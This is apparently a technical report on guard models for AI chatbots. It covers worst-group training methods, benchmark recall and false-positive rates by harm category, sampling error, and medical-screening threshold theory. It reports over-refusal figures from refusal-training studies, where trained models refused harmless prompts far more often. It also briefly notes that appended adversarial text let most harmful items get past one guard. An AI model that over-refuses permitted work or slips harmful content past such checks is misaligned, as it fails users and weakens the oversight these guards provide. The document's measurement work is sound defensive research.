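Minimax regret is a possible remedy. The regret on a group is the model's loss minus the lowest loss any available model could achieve there. In the example, regret is zero for insults and 0.40 for weapons, so training would focus on weapons. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) illustrates the difference between loss and regret with two groups of numbers. In the steady group every number is 0.1, and in the noisy group half are 0 and half are 1. The model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for everything,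 and its loss is the squared error.

| Prediction | Loss, steady group | Loss, noisy group | Regret, steady group | Regret, noisy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Group DRO selects 0.6 because the highest group loss there is 0.26 rather than 0.29. This choice slightly lowers the noisy group's loss but makes the steady group's loss six times as high. Minimax regret selects 0.3.

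Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where minimizing the worst regret works less well than Group DRO. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, a second has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4, and a third has losses of 0 and 1. Regret is measured against the best loss any model achieves on each group, which is zero on the first group because of the third model. The largest regret is therefore 0.5 for the first model and just over 0.5 for the second, so minimax regret selects the first. Group DRO more sensibly selects the second, because its highest loss is just over 0.5 rather than 0.9.

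Regret methods also require estimating the best possible loss for each group, which means training extra models. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that, in the setting it studies, these methods can become computationally intractable when the designer restricts which mixtures of groups are plausible.

To help a safety system, the method also needs groups that contain both harmful and harmless items. If every item in a group is harmful, a classifier that flags everything has zero loss on that group, so regret equals loss. A team would have to define its groups by topic, such as all questions about weapons, harmful or not. Before trying any of this, the team should have several people relabel a sample from the category with the highest loss, in case that category is badly defined.

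### Preference learning and refusal training

No developer appears to have published a guard model trained with group DRO over harm categories, or a chatbot trained that way to refuse. The closest work uses other groups or other training objectives.

Ramesh and colleagues applied worst-group training to preference learning, in which a language model learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Their method gave more weight to the two groups on which the model initially did worst. Over five runs, the method improved the worst group's results and narrowed the gap between groups. They say the groups could also be topics, or helpful and harmful requests, but their experiments don't cover these. They report that the method has no significant advantage when groups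 are equal in size and similar in difficulty.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning, grouping prompts by difficulty. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) addresses a conflict that would affect any team training on users' conversations. Privacy-protecting methods limit how much each example can influence the model, which can cancel the extra weight a small group needs. The paper's algorithm draws more examples from weak groups and adjusts the limit to match. It achieved higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods without lowering overall accuracy.

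Among experiments on refusals, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025) comes closest to training for the worst group, though it emphasizes the hardest examples rather than the weakest category. Its method had the highest or nearly the highest refusal rate of five methods in each of seven categories of harmful instructions, but these figures leave out over-refusal.

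### Harmless items need groups of their own

In the image experiments, every example belongs to a group that training is designed to protect. Harmless requests belong to no harm category, so group DRO over harm categories alone would share the main flaw of worst-category recall, which is that a model could score perfectly by flagging everything.

Ordinary refusal training can make a model better at refusing disguised harmful requests but more likely to refuse harmless ones. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared ways of teaching the model Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests that are disguised, for example as role-play. Plain training on refusals raised the refusal rate for these requests from 22.1% to 36.0%, but it also raised over-refusal on difficult harmless prompts from 25.7% to 78.9%.

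Adding harmless examples was not enough to prevent this. One of their methods used 3,500 harmless requests in the same disguises, more than the number of harmful examples, and over-refusal still rose to 69.7%. Another grouped all the disguised versions of each request and added a term to the objective that pushed the model to answer the harmless groups and refuse the harmful ones. With this method, over-refusal fell to 17.4% and refusal of harmful requests rose to 46.7%. It did less well with a Llama model, where over-refusal rose from 30.9% to 38.9%, though plain refusal training had raised it to 75.4%. But in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), longer safety training did not increase over-refusal, and one method reduced both over-refusal and successful attacks.

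*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* describes the usual safety training as having one term for refusals and another for preserving general abilities, including answers to harmless questions. Making harmless items a group in group DRO has a similar purpose, but the objective treats all groups alike, which can lead to many more false alarms. Classifier B, in the earlier example, misses 20% of its worst category and wrongly flags 2% of harmless items. Suppose a new classifier has a rate of 15% for both. Its highest group error is lower than B's, but on 10,000 harmless items it raises 1,500 false alarms instead of 200. To prevent this, the team can multiply the harmless group's loss by a constant, such as 10, so that a 2% false-positive rate counts as much as a 20% miss rate. This constant is a cost ratio, like those used to set thresholds.

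A single harmless group can also hide serious over-refusal. If 1% of harmless requests are about chemistry and the system blocks half of them, the overall false-positive rate rises by only half a percentage point. Harmless chemistry questions, which can resemble weapons requests, therefore need their own group, as do conversations about grief, which can resemble those about self-harm. In CivilComments, for example, non-toxic comments that mention an identity form a separate group. Some of these similar groups will be hard to tell apart, however, and group DRO will then put most of its weight on them.

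Training for the worst group can work even with imperfect category labels. In a variant of the CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. Items that belong to several categories are harder to handle, because the algorithm is designed for one group per example. A team could count such an item in each of its categories, or only in the most serious one.

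Whichever method a team uses, it should compare the resulting classifiers at the same false-positive rate, with thresholds set on held-out harmless traffic.

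## Benchmarks of guard models, category by category

In published comparisons of guard models, researchers often run each model once, at its default setting, and rank the models by an average. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, also used one setting per model, but they report recall for every model in every category, so the models can also be ranked by worst-category recall. They tested 14 open models on 79,331 English texts, 54.7% of them unsafe. The eight harm categories are violence, hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation.

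### Two rankings of 14 guards

The table lists the models in order of F1. The false-positive rates follow from the published precision and recall.

| Model | F1 | Lowest recall | Where | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety | 0.761 | 0.612 | Threats | 31% |
| Qwen Guard | 0.756 | 0.726 | Threats | 46% |
| WildGuard | 0.734 | 0.560 | Profanity | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.726 | 0.516 | Threats | 25% |
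| MD-Judge | 0.720 | 0.431 | Profanity | 31% |
| DynaGuard | 0.715 | 0.480 | Profanity | 24% |
| DuoGuard | 0.693 | 0.238 | Threats | 24% |
| EthicalEye | 0.635 | 0.186 | Violence | 36% |
| GuardReasoner | 0.604 | 0.189 | Profanity | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.586 | 0.144 | Profanity | 12% |
| PoliteGuard | 0.578 | 0.344 | Health misinformation | 54% |
| Llama Guard | 0.468 | 0.121 | Profanity | 11% |
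| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0.380 | 0.086 | Profanity | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 0.254 | 0.036 | Violence | 10% |

Nvidia's Nemotron Safety leads on F1 by less than half a point, and Alibaba's Qwen Guard leads on worst-category recall by 11 points. Further down, the two rankings mostly match. The main exception is PoliteGuard, a politeness classifier that ranks eleventh on F1 but seventh on worst-category recall. It flags more than half of the safe items, and flagging that freely raises recall in every category.

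Half of the models score lowest on profanity, arguably the mildest of the eight categories. ShieldGemma, whose own policy has only four categories, catches 96% of self-harm items but 14% of profanity items. A low score on profanity may mean only that a guard's developers never intended it to block swearing.

### The price of Qwen Guard's lead

In the published confusion matrices, Qwen Guard wrongly flags 46% of safe items and Nemotron 39%. The paper's precision and recall figures match the matrix for Qwen Guard but imply 31% for Nemotron. The 31% figure is probably right, because the matrix would give Nemotron an F1 of only 0.738, which would put Qwen Guard first on both rankings.

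Much of Qwen Guard's 11-point lead in recall on threats comes from flagging more. If an operator of Nemotron also blocked a random 21.5% of everything the model lets through, the false-positive rate would rise to 46%, the same as Qwen Guard's, and recall on threats would rise from 0.61 to about 0.70. That would close eight of the 11 points, and lowering Nemotron's threshold should do better than blocking at random.

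Qwen Guard outputs "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Its high recall depends on Harsh and colleagues' decision to count "controversial" as unsafe.

| Treatment of "controversial" | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 46.8% | 89.1% | 61.3% | 7% |
| Unsafe | 84.0% | 68.8% | 75.6% | 46% |

They defend counting "controversial" as harmful because it catches another 37 percentage points of the harmful content. But it also flags another 39 points of the safe content, which means the label was slightly more common among safe items than harmful ones on this test. F1 still rose by 14 points, because more than half of the items are harmful and almost any extra flagging then raises F1. A model that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.707, better than eight of the 14 guards.

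The label also allows a rough comparison at equal false-positive rates. An operator could lower Qwen Guard's rate to Nemotron's 31% by blocking a random 62% of the controversial items. Qwen Guard would then catch about 70% of harmful items, compared with 77% for Nemotron. Harsh and colleagues do not report how the controversial items are distributed across categories, so the same calculation cannot be done for threats.

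They rank the models by recall throughout because they assume that missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content, but they do not estimate the harm from either error. The assumption is surely true for some categories but hard to believe for profanity. A guard that blocks nearly half of harmless content would be unusable in most chatbots if that rate held in ordinary traffic.

### Where the safe items come from

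It probably would not carry over. All 35,938 safe items come from one source, RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text that an automated tool, the Perspective API, scored for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues called a text unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. About 79% of the "safe" items score between 0.3 and 0.5, so most are borderline. If only items at or below 0.3 count as safe, the false-positive rates drop to about 25% for Qwen Guard and 9% for Nemotron.

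Changing the cutoff also changes which model ranks first on F1. At 0.3, Qwen Guard leads Nemotron by 0.819 to 0.756. At 0.7, Qwen Guard falls to tenth place with 0.494, and Granite Guardian leads with 0.553. Harsh and colleagues describe the rankings as stable across cutoffs, which is about right for recall but not for F1.

The benchmark's safe items have no harm category, so it has no false-positive rate for each category. A reader can't tell whether a guard that catches most threats also blocks crime fiction. The benchmark also leaves out weapons, terrorism, cybercrime and fraud, which were assigned to other headings such as security.

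Even within this data set, the lowest recall depends on how one groups the items. StrongREJECT, one of the four sources, contributes 154 forbidden prompts. WildGuard, Nemotron and several others caught all of them, but Qwen Guard caught only 84, or 55%. If one groups the items by source rather than by kind of harm, Nemotron ranks higher, because its lowest recall is 0.73 and Qwen Guard's is 0.55.

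### Recall near zero

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guards on categories drawn from more than 150 policy documents, including the EU's AI Act and data protection law (GDPR). For each rule, they had a language model write violations, then edit each one slightly to make it harmless. Every category therefore has safe items that closely match its harmful ones. This matching makes the test hard, but the safe items provide the false-positive rates that the 14-model comparison lacks.

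The table covers five of the stronger guards on user queries in 16 GDPR categories, with about 100 harmful and 100 safe items in each.

| Guard | Mean F1 | Mean recall | Lowest recall | Mean false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis Defensive | 0.843 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 13% |
| MDJudge 2 | 0.835 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 22% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.824 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 22% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 0.768 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 51% |
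| WildGuard | 0.672 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 74% |

The pattern is the same as with Nemotron and Qwen Guard, but stronger. Aegis Defensive has the best F1 but misses two-thirds of the violations in its weakest category. Granite Guardian 3B has the highest worst-category recall but flags half of the safe queries. WildGuard shows why each category needs both recall and a false positive rate. In its weakest category, it flagged 41% of the harmful queries and all of the safe ones, so reversing its verdicts there would catch more harmful queries and flag no safe ones.

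At the other end, ShieldGemma 2B, OpenAI's older text moderation model and MDJudge 1 caught none of the harmful queries in any of the 16 categories, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 0.2% of them. These scores are a poor measure of the models' quality. OpenAI's 13 categories, for example, don't include privacy, so its moderation tools aren't designed to flag a plan to misuse personal data. An operator who needs that protection should still know that these products don't provide it.

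The AI Act results need more caution. On queries in that part of the test, all 19 guards flagged the safe items more often, on average, than the harmful ones. LlamaGuard 2 flagged 50% of the harmful queries and 91% of the safe ones. Guards from different makers are very unlikely to all confuse safe queries with harmful ones. Either there is a problem with the labels, or the edits made the safe versions sound more alarming than the originals, so recall on these queries is not good evidence about any guard.

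Kang and colleagues also found that a rising average can hide a decline in one category. Over four generations of Meta's LlamaGuard, mean F1 on Instagram's policy categories rose from 0.29 to 0.61, largely because of gains in neglected categories such as misinformation. On hate speech, however, the score fell from 0.78 in the third generation to 0.73 in the fourth.

All these figures are for users who don't try to evade the guard. When Kang and colleagues appended adversarial text to harmful items that five leading guards had all caught, 93% of the items got past Granite Guardian 5B and 20% got past WildGuard. Recall on plain requests therefore overestimates recall in practice in categories where determined people look for ways around the guard.

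Training a guard on the operator's own categories helps when the guard's policy differs from the operator's, though less than it first appears. Mo and colleagues scored guards on telling safe from unsafe and on choosing the right category from 15. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 80% on the first task and a macro F1 of 27% on the second. After fine-tuning on the benchmark's categories, it reached 91% and 71%. On two data sources kept out of training, the fine-tuned model scored 37% and 19%. Part of that drop is due to the lower share of harmful items in those sources, but most operators' traffic will also differ from any benchmark.

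### Scores that cannot be read as recall

OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category of its current moderation model. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A score of 0.637 does not mean that the model catches 64% of threatening harassment. OpenAI ran the tests in September 2024 and has not included newer data sets or models.

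The areas are also hard to compare across categories. A classifier that guesses at random has an area equal to the category's prevalence, so rare categories tend to score lower even when the model separates them equally well. All seven of OpenAI's narrow categories score below the broad category that contains them, for example 0.637 against 0.832 for harassment, and 0.673 and 0.826 against 0.841 for self-harm. The narrow categories may be harder to detect, or just rarer. OpenAI does not give the number of items in each category, which would help settle this. Threats also come last in the 14-model comparison, with an average recall of 43%, which is some evidence that they are hard to detect.

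The Artificial Analysis comparison has better safe prompts but no harm categories. It uses 7,232 prompts from three sources. ToxicChat supplies 5,083 prompts that people sent to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. XSTest supplies 450, including 250 harmless ones with words that often appear in harmful requests, and WildGuardTest supplies the rest. The average F1 counts each source equally, so one XSTest prompt has roughly 11 times the weight of a ToxicChat prompt.

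Artificial Analysis reports recall and specificity (the share of safe content that a guard allows) for each source, and bases its advice on the split between them. It recommends that social platforms and creative tools favor specificity, and that services in medicine or child safety favor recall. For medical and child safety services, it adds that recall on the harms specific to the service matters more than overall F1. This advice is sensible, but the results don't separate child safety from fraud, so these services can't use them to choose a guard.

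### Comparing guards at the same false-positive rate

In November 2026, Ovalle and colleagues compared Iris Content Guard with seven other open models at matched false-positive rates, which removes these differences in default settings. Their results include the larger Qwen guard, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, with "controversial" counted as safe and as unsafe.

| "Controversial" counts as | F1 on requests | Safe requests flagged by default | Harmful requests caught at 5% | At 10% |
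|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 78.4% | 29.3% | 43.2% | 57.9% |
| Safe | 64.0% | 5.9% | 47.1% | 61.9% |

The version with the much higher F1 catches slightly less at either limit, but on assistant responses it catches slightly more at the 5% limit (66.3% against 64.9%). The 14-point difference in F1 came almost entirely from how readily each version flags content.

GPT-OSS Safeguard, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open guard, changes rank even more between the two tests. Harsh and colleagues ranked it thirteenth of 14, with 25% recall. At the 5% limit in the test by Ovalle and colleagues, it caught 66.1% of harmful requests, well ahead of Qwen3Guard. The tests differ in content as well as method, since one consists mostly of toxic text and the other of requests to an assistant. Still, anyone who rejected the model for its recall at the default setting would have rejected one of the better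 options.

Ovalle and colleagues publish only the best result among the other models in each category, but that is enough to compare worst categories. No other model caught more than 56.3% of harmful requests about sex crimes, so none can have a worst-category recall above 56.3%, while Iris Content Guard's is 61.1%. For harmful responses, no other model caught more than 43% in non-sexual child safety, while Iris Content Guard's lowest recall is 86.2%, for violence. At this limit, the model with the best F1 therefore also has the highest worst-category recall, so there is no need to choose between the two goals. However, Reflection tested its own model on its own benchmark, and had trained the model on the policy that the benchmark uses.

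A guard model's recall in a category can also differ between requests and responses. Iris Content Guard catches 61.1% of requests about chemical weapons but 91.7% of harmful responses about them. A system that checks both should miss fewer cases than either figure alone suggests, though the errors of the two checks will not be independent.

Guard models that reason in writing before giving a verdict lose recall when the false-positive rate is held low. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned a Llama model to classify safety and tested it with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy, but at a 1% false-positive rate it cut recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. In one example, the probability the model gave that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. No threshold can separate such errors from correct verdicts, because the model gives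 both near-certain scores. Combining the scores from both modes recovered much of the lost recall.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports the same problem in a guard for images and text. 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were zero or one, and at a 1% limit it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Ovalle and colleagues found mixed results. Qwen3.8-27B caught 66.1% of harmful requests at its highest reasoning setting and 70.6% at a low one, while GPT-OSS Safeguard improved from 40.6% to 66.1% with more reasoning, although those two runs used different server software.

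A very low false-positive limit also requires many safe items. *BioFirewall* (2026), on screening for biosecurity, points out that with 362 safe items, about four of them determine a 1% threshold, so the true false-positive rate could easily be 0.5% or 2.5%. About 85 safe requests determine the 5% threshold in the Iris test, so it is steadier. When Ovalle and colleagues chose the threshold on one part of the data and measured recall on another, no model's recall changed by more than 1.2 points.

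### How low the lowest score falls by chance

Errors in the recall figures cause more trouble, because worst-category recall tends to select a category whose measured recall is low by chance. Suppose a guard's true recall is 0.90 in each of ten categories, and a benchmark has 50 harmful items per category. The guard misses five items per category on average, but the number varies between categories. The binomial distribution gives the chance of at most k misses in a single category, and raising that chance to the tenth power gives the chance that all ten categories have at most k misses.

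| Most misses in any category | Lowest measured recall | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 0.88 or higher | 7% |
| 7 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.84 | 28% |
| 9 | 0.82 | 23% |
| 10 or more | 0.80 or lower | 22% |

The lowest score averages about 0.83. Someone who takes it as the guard's true performance in that category will see a seven-point weakness that does not exist. With 500 items per category, the average is about 0.88, so larger samples reduce the error but do not remove it.

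The same effect can make useless repairs look successful. If the team spends a month on the category that scored 0.83 and achieves nothing, a fresh test will give 0.90 on average. To find out whether the work helped, the team needs to test the old and new versions on the same fresh items.

Unequal category sizes make this worse. Small categories tend to appear at both ends of a ranking just because they are small. Suppose nine categories have 500 items each and one has 20, again with a true recall of 0.90 everywhere. The small category comes out lowest about a third of the time, compared with a tenth if all the categories were the same size. It also comes out highest more than a third of the time.

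Research on fairness between demographic groups has the same problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that the usual measures exaggerate gaps between groups, especially small ones, and can show a gap where performance is identical. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, does not fix this, because it gives an interval around a figure that is already too high. Some analysts respond by dropping small groups, but doing the same with harm categories would often exclude the most serious ones.

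Chance does not explain all the gaps in the benchmarks above. Threats are one of the larger categories in the 14-model comparison, so the difference between 0.73 and 0.61 is not sampling error. The Iris figure for chemical weapons is based on 157 items and is about five standard errors below the guard's overall recall. It is less certain that chemical weapons are the worst of the 14 categories, because the next lowest, child safety at 73.3%, has only 90 items.

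### Small, grave categories

Benchmarks tend to have the least data in the categories where a miss matters most. In the 14-model comparison, 173 of more than 79,000 items are about self-harm. On those 173 items, Qwen Guard's recall is 0.977 (95% interval about 0.94–0.99) and Nemotron's is 0.931 (about 0.88–0.96).

Establishing a high floor for recall takes far more data than that. Iris Content Guard caught all 75 harmful responses about fraud, but this only means that its recall in that category is at least 96%, with 95% confidence. Showing recall of at least 99% takes 299 items with no misses, 473 with one miss, or 628 with two. These numbers come from the same formula as for setting a threshold.

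A regulator who wanted proof for ten categories would not need a stricter test in each one, because a guard with a true weakness in any category would have at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test. But even a good guard, with a true recall of 0.999 in every category, would get through ten tests of 299 items without a miss only about 5% of the time. A fair test needs thousands of items per category, so that it can allow a few misses.

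Where such samples don't exist, an operator can apply its floors to the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the measured recall. Iris Content Guard met a 70% floor on 13 kinds of harmful request, but only six still pass if the lower end of the 95% interval has to exceed 70%. Its true recall on the other seven, including self-harm and child safety, may well be above the floor, but samples of 87 to 110 items are too small to establish that. Under this rule, whoever vouches for the guard has to prove that it meets the floor, which gives them a reason to collect more test items for categories with too little evidence.

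Pooling starts from the assumption that categories have something in common. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives a simple correction for the spread between groups:

true variance ≈ observed variance − average sampling variance,

with negative results set to zero. For the 14 Iris request categories, the measured recalls have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and the correction reduces it to 6.4. Most of the variation is therefore real. The same numbers can improve the estimate for each category by moving it toward the mean of 79%, and moving it further when the sample is small. Chemical weapons go from 61% to about 66%. If the sample had been 20 items with a recall of 60%, the estimate would be about 74%.

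The 74% estimate is a reasonable best guess, but relying on it is risky because it comes mostly from other kinds of harm, and a guard that is good at catching fraud may be poor at catching requests about nerve agents. Pooling only similar categories reduces this problem without solving it. The interval for the three weapons categories combined is 67–76%, much narrower than the 53–68% for chemical weapons alone, but the combined figure doesn't show the 20-point difference between biological and chemical weapons. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding where to look next, but the lower bound from a grave category's own items is a safer basis for setting that category's floor, even when the bound is very low.

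All of these calculations treat test items as independent. Benchmark authors often ask a language model for several examples of each rule, and Kang and colleagues requested them in batches of five or ten. A guard that misses one example is likely to miss its near-copies, so 299 variations on ten requests provide little more evidence than the ten alone. For a category of grave harm, a team may learn more by testing 50 requests written by different experts and reading every miss closely.

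## Medical screening: how thresholds are set where lives are at stake

Breast screening programs also look for rare, serious cases among mostly harmless ones, and they have spent decades deciding how many false alarms to accept. Because they follow women for years after screening, researchers can measure how changing the threshold affects the number of missed cancers and unnecessary hospital visits. The theory behind these thresholds began with the smaller problem of whether to treat a single patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

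### From values to a treatment threshold

A doctor who treats too readily harms healthy people, and one who waits for certainty lets sick people get worse. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer put a number on this choice in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. Treating and waiting are equally good when the probability of disease is

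1 / (1 + B/H).

The threshold for treating a patient follows the same cost-ratio rule as a classifier's threshold. If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes two extremes. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

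Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of ordering a test first, which gives two thresholds instead of one. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor does nothing, above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor treats without testing, and in between the doctor tests and treats only if the result is positive. Suppose B is again nine times H, and a harmless test catches 90% of sick people and clears 90% of healthy ones. The two thresholds are then 1.2% and 50%. Testing outside this range can't change the decision, because below 1.2% even a positive result leaves the probability of disease under 10%, the point above which treatment is expected to do more good than harm, and above 50% even a negative result leaves it over 10%.

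A moderation team with human reviewers has the same three options, with review as the test. The range in which testing is worthwhile shrinks if the test itself does harm. Review does some harm because it takes staff time and exposes private conversations.

B also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking only if a patient's risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, because a tenth of 10% equals the 1% risk of the side effect. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. In a safety system, blocking is the treatment, and it does little good if the user can find the same instructions elsewhere. That raises the right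 threshold for a category, however severe the harm, and no score built from recall reflects this.

Patients also disagree about how bad each outcome is. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) multiplies the harm of treatment by a number for how bad the patient considers it. A patient who thought the drug's side effect half as bad as a heart attack would take the weaker drug at a risk of 5%.

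The formula has influenced theory more than practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that doctors have not used it widely because its thresholds often looked implausibly far from those doctors worked with. Many guidelines on blood clots call a five-year recurrence risk above 30% high, 15% intermediate and 3% or less low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell where these figures came from.

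### Net benefit and decision curves

In 2006 the statistician Andrew Vickers and his colleague Elena Elkin turned the treatment threshold into a score for comparing tests. The formula, as Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) give it in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p / (1 − p),

where n is the number of patients and p is the lowest risk at which a patient would want to act.

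Suppose a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were above 20%, but not if it were below. At exactly 20%, he is undecided. Of five men at that risk, on average one has cancer and four would have an unnecessary biopsy, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. With p as his threshold, p / (1 − p) is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter.

A hypothetical test in the 2019 guide illustrates the full calculation. The test is for men whose blood results are already suspicious, one in ten of whom has a dangerous cancer. It catches 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men, so among 1,000 men it finds 40 cancers and leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 men, measured in cancers found.

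| Acts at a risk of | A missed cancer counts as | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy after a positive test | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 unnecessary biopsies | 52.6 | 35.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −125 | 17.5 | 0 |

At a 20% threshold, the test's score is 40 − 90/4 = 17.5, which means the program does as much good as one that found 17.5 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. A man who would act at a 5% risk of cancer should skip the test and have the biopsy, because the test misses 60% of cancers, which is too many for someone that worried about cancer.

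A decision curve plots the result of this calculation for every plausible p. In the 2008 paper, Vickers and colleagues plotted one for 740 men, 192 of whom had prostate cancer. Using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy was better than biopsying everyone once p reached about 10%, and better than biopsying no one until about 90%. The researchers guessed that most men's thresholds lie between 10% and 40%. The model was the best option across that range, so men with different thresholds could still agree to use it.

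Experts can disagree as much as patients do. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant, which helps surgeons decide how much to remove. The usual risk threshold is 10%, but clinicians from different countries gave values from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. At 40%, the limit is 1.5. If specialists in one disease differ nearly thirteenfold in how many unnecessary operations they would accept, a safety team is unlikely to agree on a single severity weight for weapons or self-harm.

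Net benefit can also help decide how many false positives to allow. Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests when allowed to flag 5% of safe ones, and 88.6% when allowed to flag 10%. Suppose it does equally well on live traffic in which one request in a hundred is harmful. Among 10,000 requests, the higher limit would catch ten more harmful ones but wrongly flag 495 more safe ones. That trade is worthwhile if a miss is at least 50 times as bad as a false flag, which seems plausible for chemical weapons but not for insults.

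Van Calster and colleagues argue that a recall floor, such as a rule that a test must find at least 90% of cancers, has no basis in decision theory, even if it sounds reasonable, because the threshold that satisfies it depends on how common the disease is and how many false alarms the test gives. Suppose that raising a test's recall from 85% to 90% means clearing 80% of healthy people instead of 90%. In a cancer clinic where half of the patients have the disease, 1,000 tests would find 25 more cancers and give 50 more false alarms, or two per extra cancer found. In a population where 1% have it, 1,000 tests would find an average of 0.5 more cancers and give 99 more false alarms, or 198 per extra cancer found. The same floor therefore implies very different weights for a missed cancer relative to a false alarm in the two groups.

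This is a good reason to recompute the severity weight that a floor implies whenever traffic changes, but a weaker reason to have no floors. Outsiders can check whether a system has met a floor, but not a severity weight that exists only in the operator's calculations. Medical programs have found such checks useful enough to build their standards around them.

### The Youden index

Researchers who don't want to decide how to weigh missed cases against false alarms often set the threshold where the Youden index is highest. The index is recall plus specificity (the true negative rate), minus 1. It gives recall and specificity equal weight, and William Youden wrote in 1950 that it "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives".

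Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that the index weights a miss and a false alarm equally only when half of the population has the disease. In one of his examples, 30 of 120 people are sick. Missing one of them lowers recall by 1/30, while one false alarm among the 90 healthy people lowers specificity by 1/90, so a miss counts as three false alarms. If 90 were sick and 30 healthy, a miss would count as a third of a false alarm. In general, a miss counts as (1 − P) / P false alarms, where P is the prevalence. Smits points out that an oncologist who used the index would have to regard a missed lung cancer as less serious in men than in women, merely because more men have the disease. The unweighted mean of recalls has the same fault.

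Smits defends the index for some screening, arguing that a heavy weight on misses is reasonable when a disease is rare and a positive result only sends people to a doctor. But Van Calster and colleagues call the search for such a threshold detached from how clinicians work.

A simulation from California shows how much depends on this choice. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) used 114,229 mammograms, 864 of them from women with cancer, to simulate an AI model removing the least suspicious ones before a radiologist saw them. They compared a cutoff that maximizes the Youden index with one chosen to avoid any overall rise in missed cancers.

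| | Youden cutoff | No rise in missed cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that no radiologist reads | 75% | 36% |
| Cancers among them | 223 | 49 |
| Of these, cancers that radiologists had caught | 141 | 30 |
| Estimated additional missed cancers | 121 | 0 |

The last row assumes that radiologists with fewer scans to read would find 30% of the cancers they now overlook. Bernstein and colleagues say the true figure is unknown. If it were 10%, even the cautious cutoff would result in about 17 more missed cancers.

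With 131 healthy women for every woman with cancer, the Youden index gives one cancer that the AI removes from the radiologists' queue the same weight as 131 unnecessary readings. That ratio looks far too low, because the woman never hears about a false positive here and it takes up only a radiologist's time. The cutoff that maximizes the index can therefore be a poor choice for patients.

### What one more point of call-backs buys

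*Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) reports a study called ROCS, which measured the tradeoff among Dutch radiologists during their normal work. ("Recall rate" in the title means the share of screened women called back for more tests.) Between March and June 2019, 21 radiologists made 40,829 readings of mammograms from 32,980 women. Besides giving their usual verdict, they used a tablet to rate each scan from −100 (no suspicion) to 100 (highest suspicion). The researchers waited until 2024 to collect the outcomes so they could count cancers that appeared within two years of a scan that looked clear.

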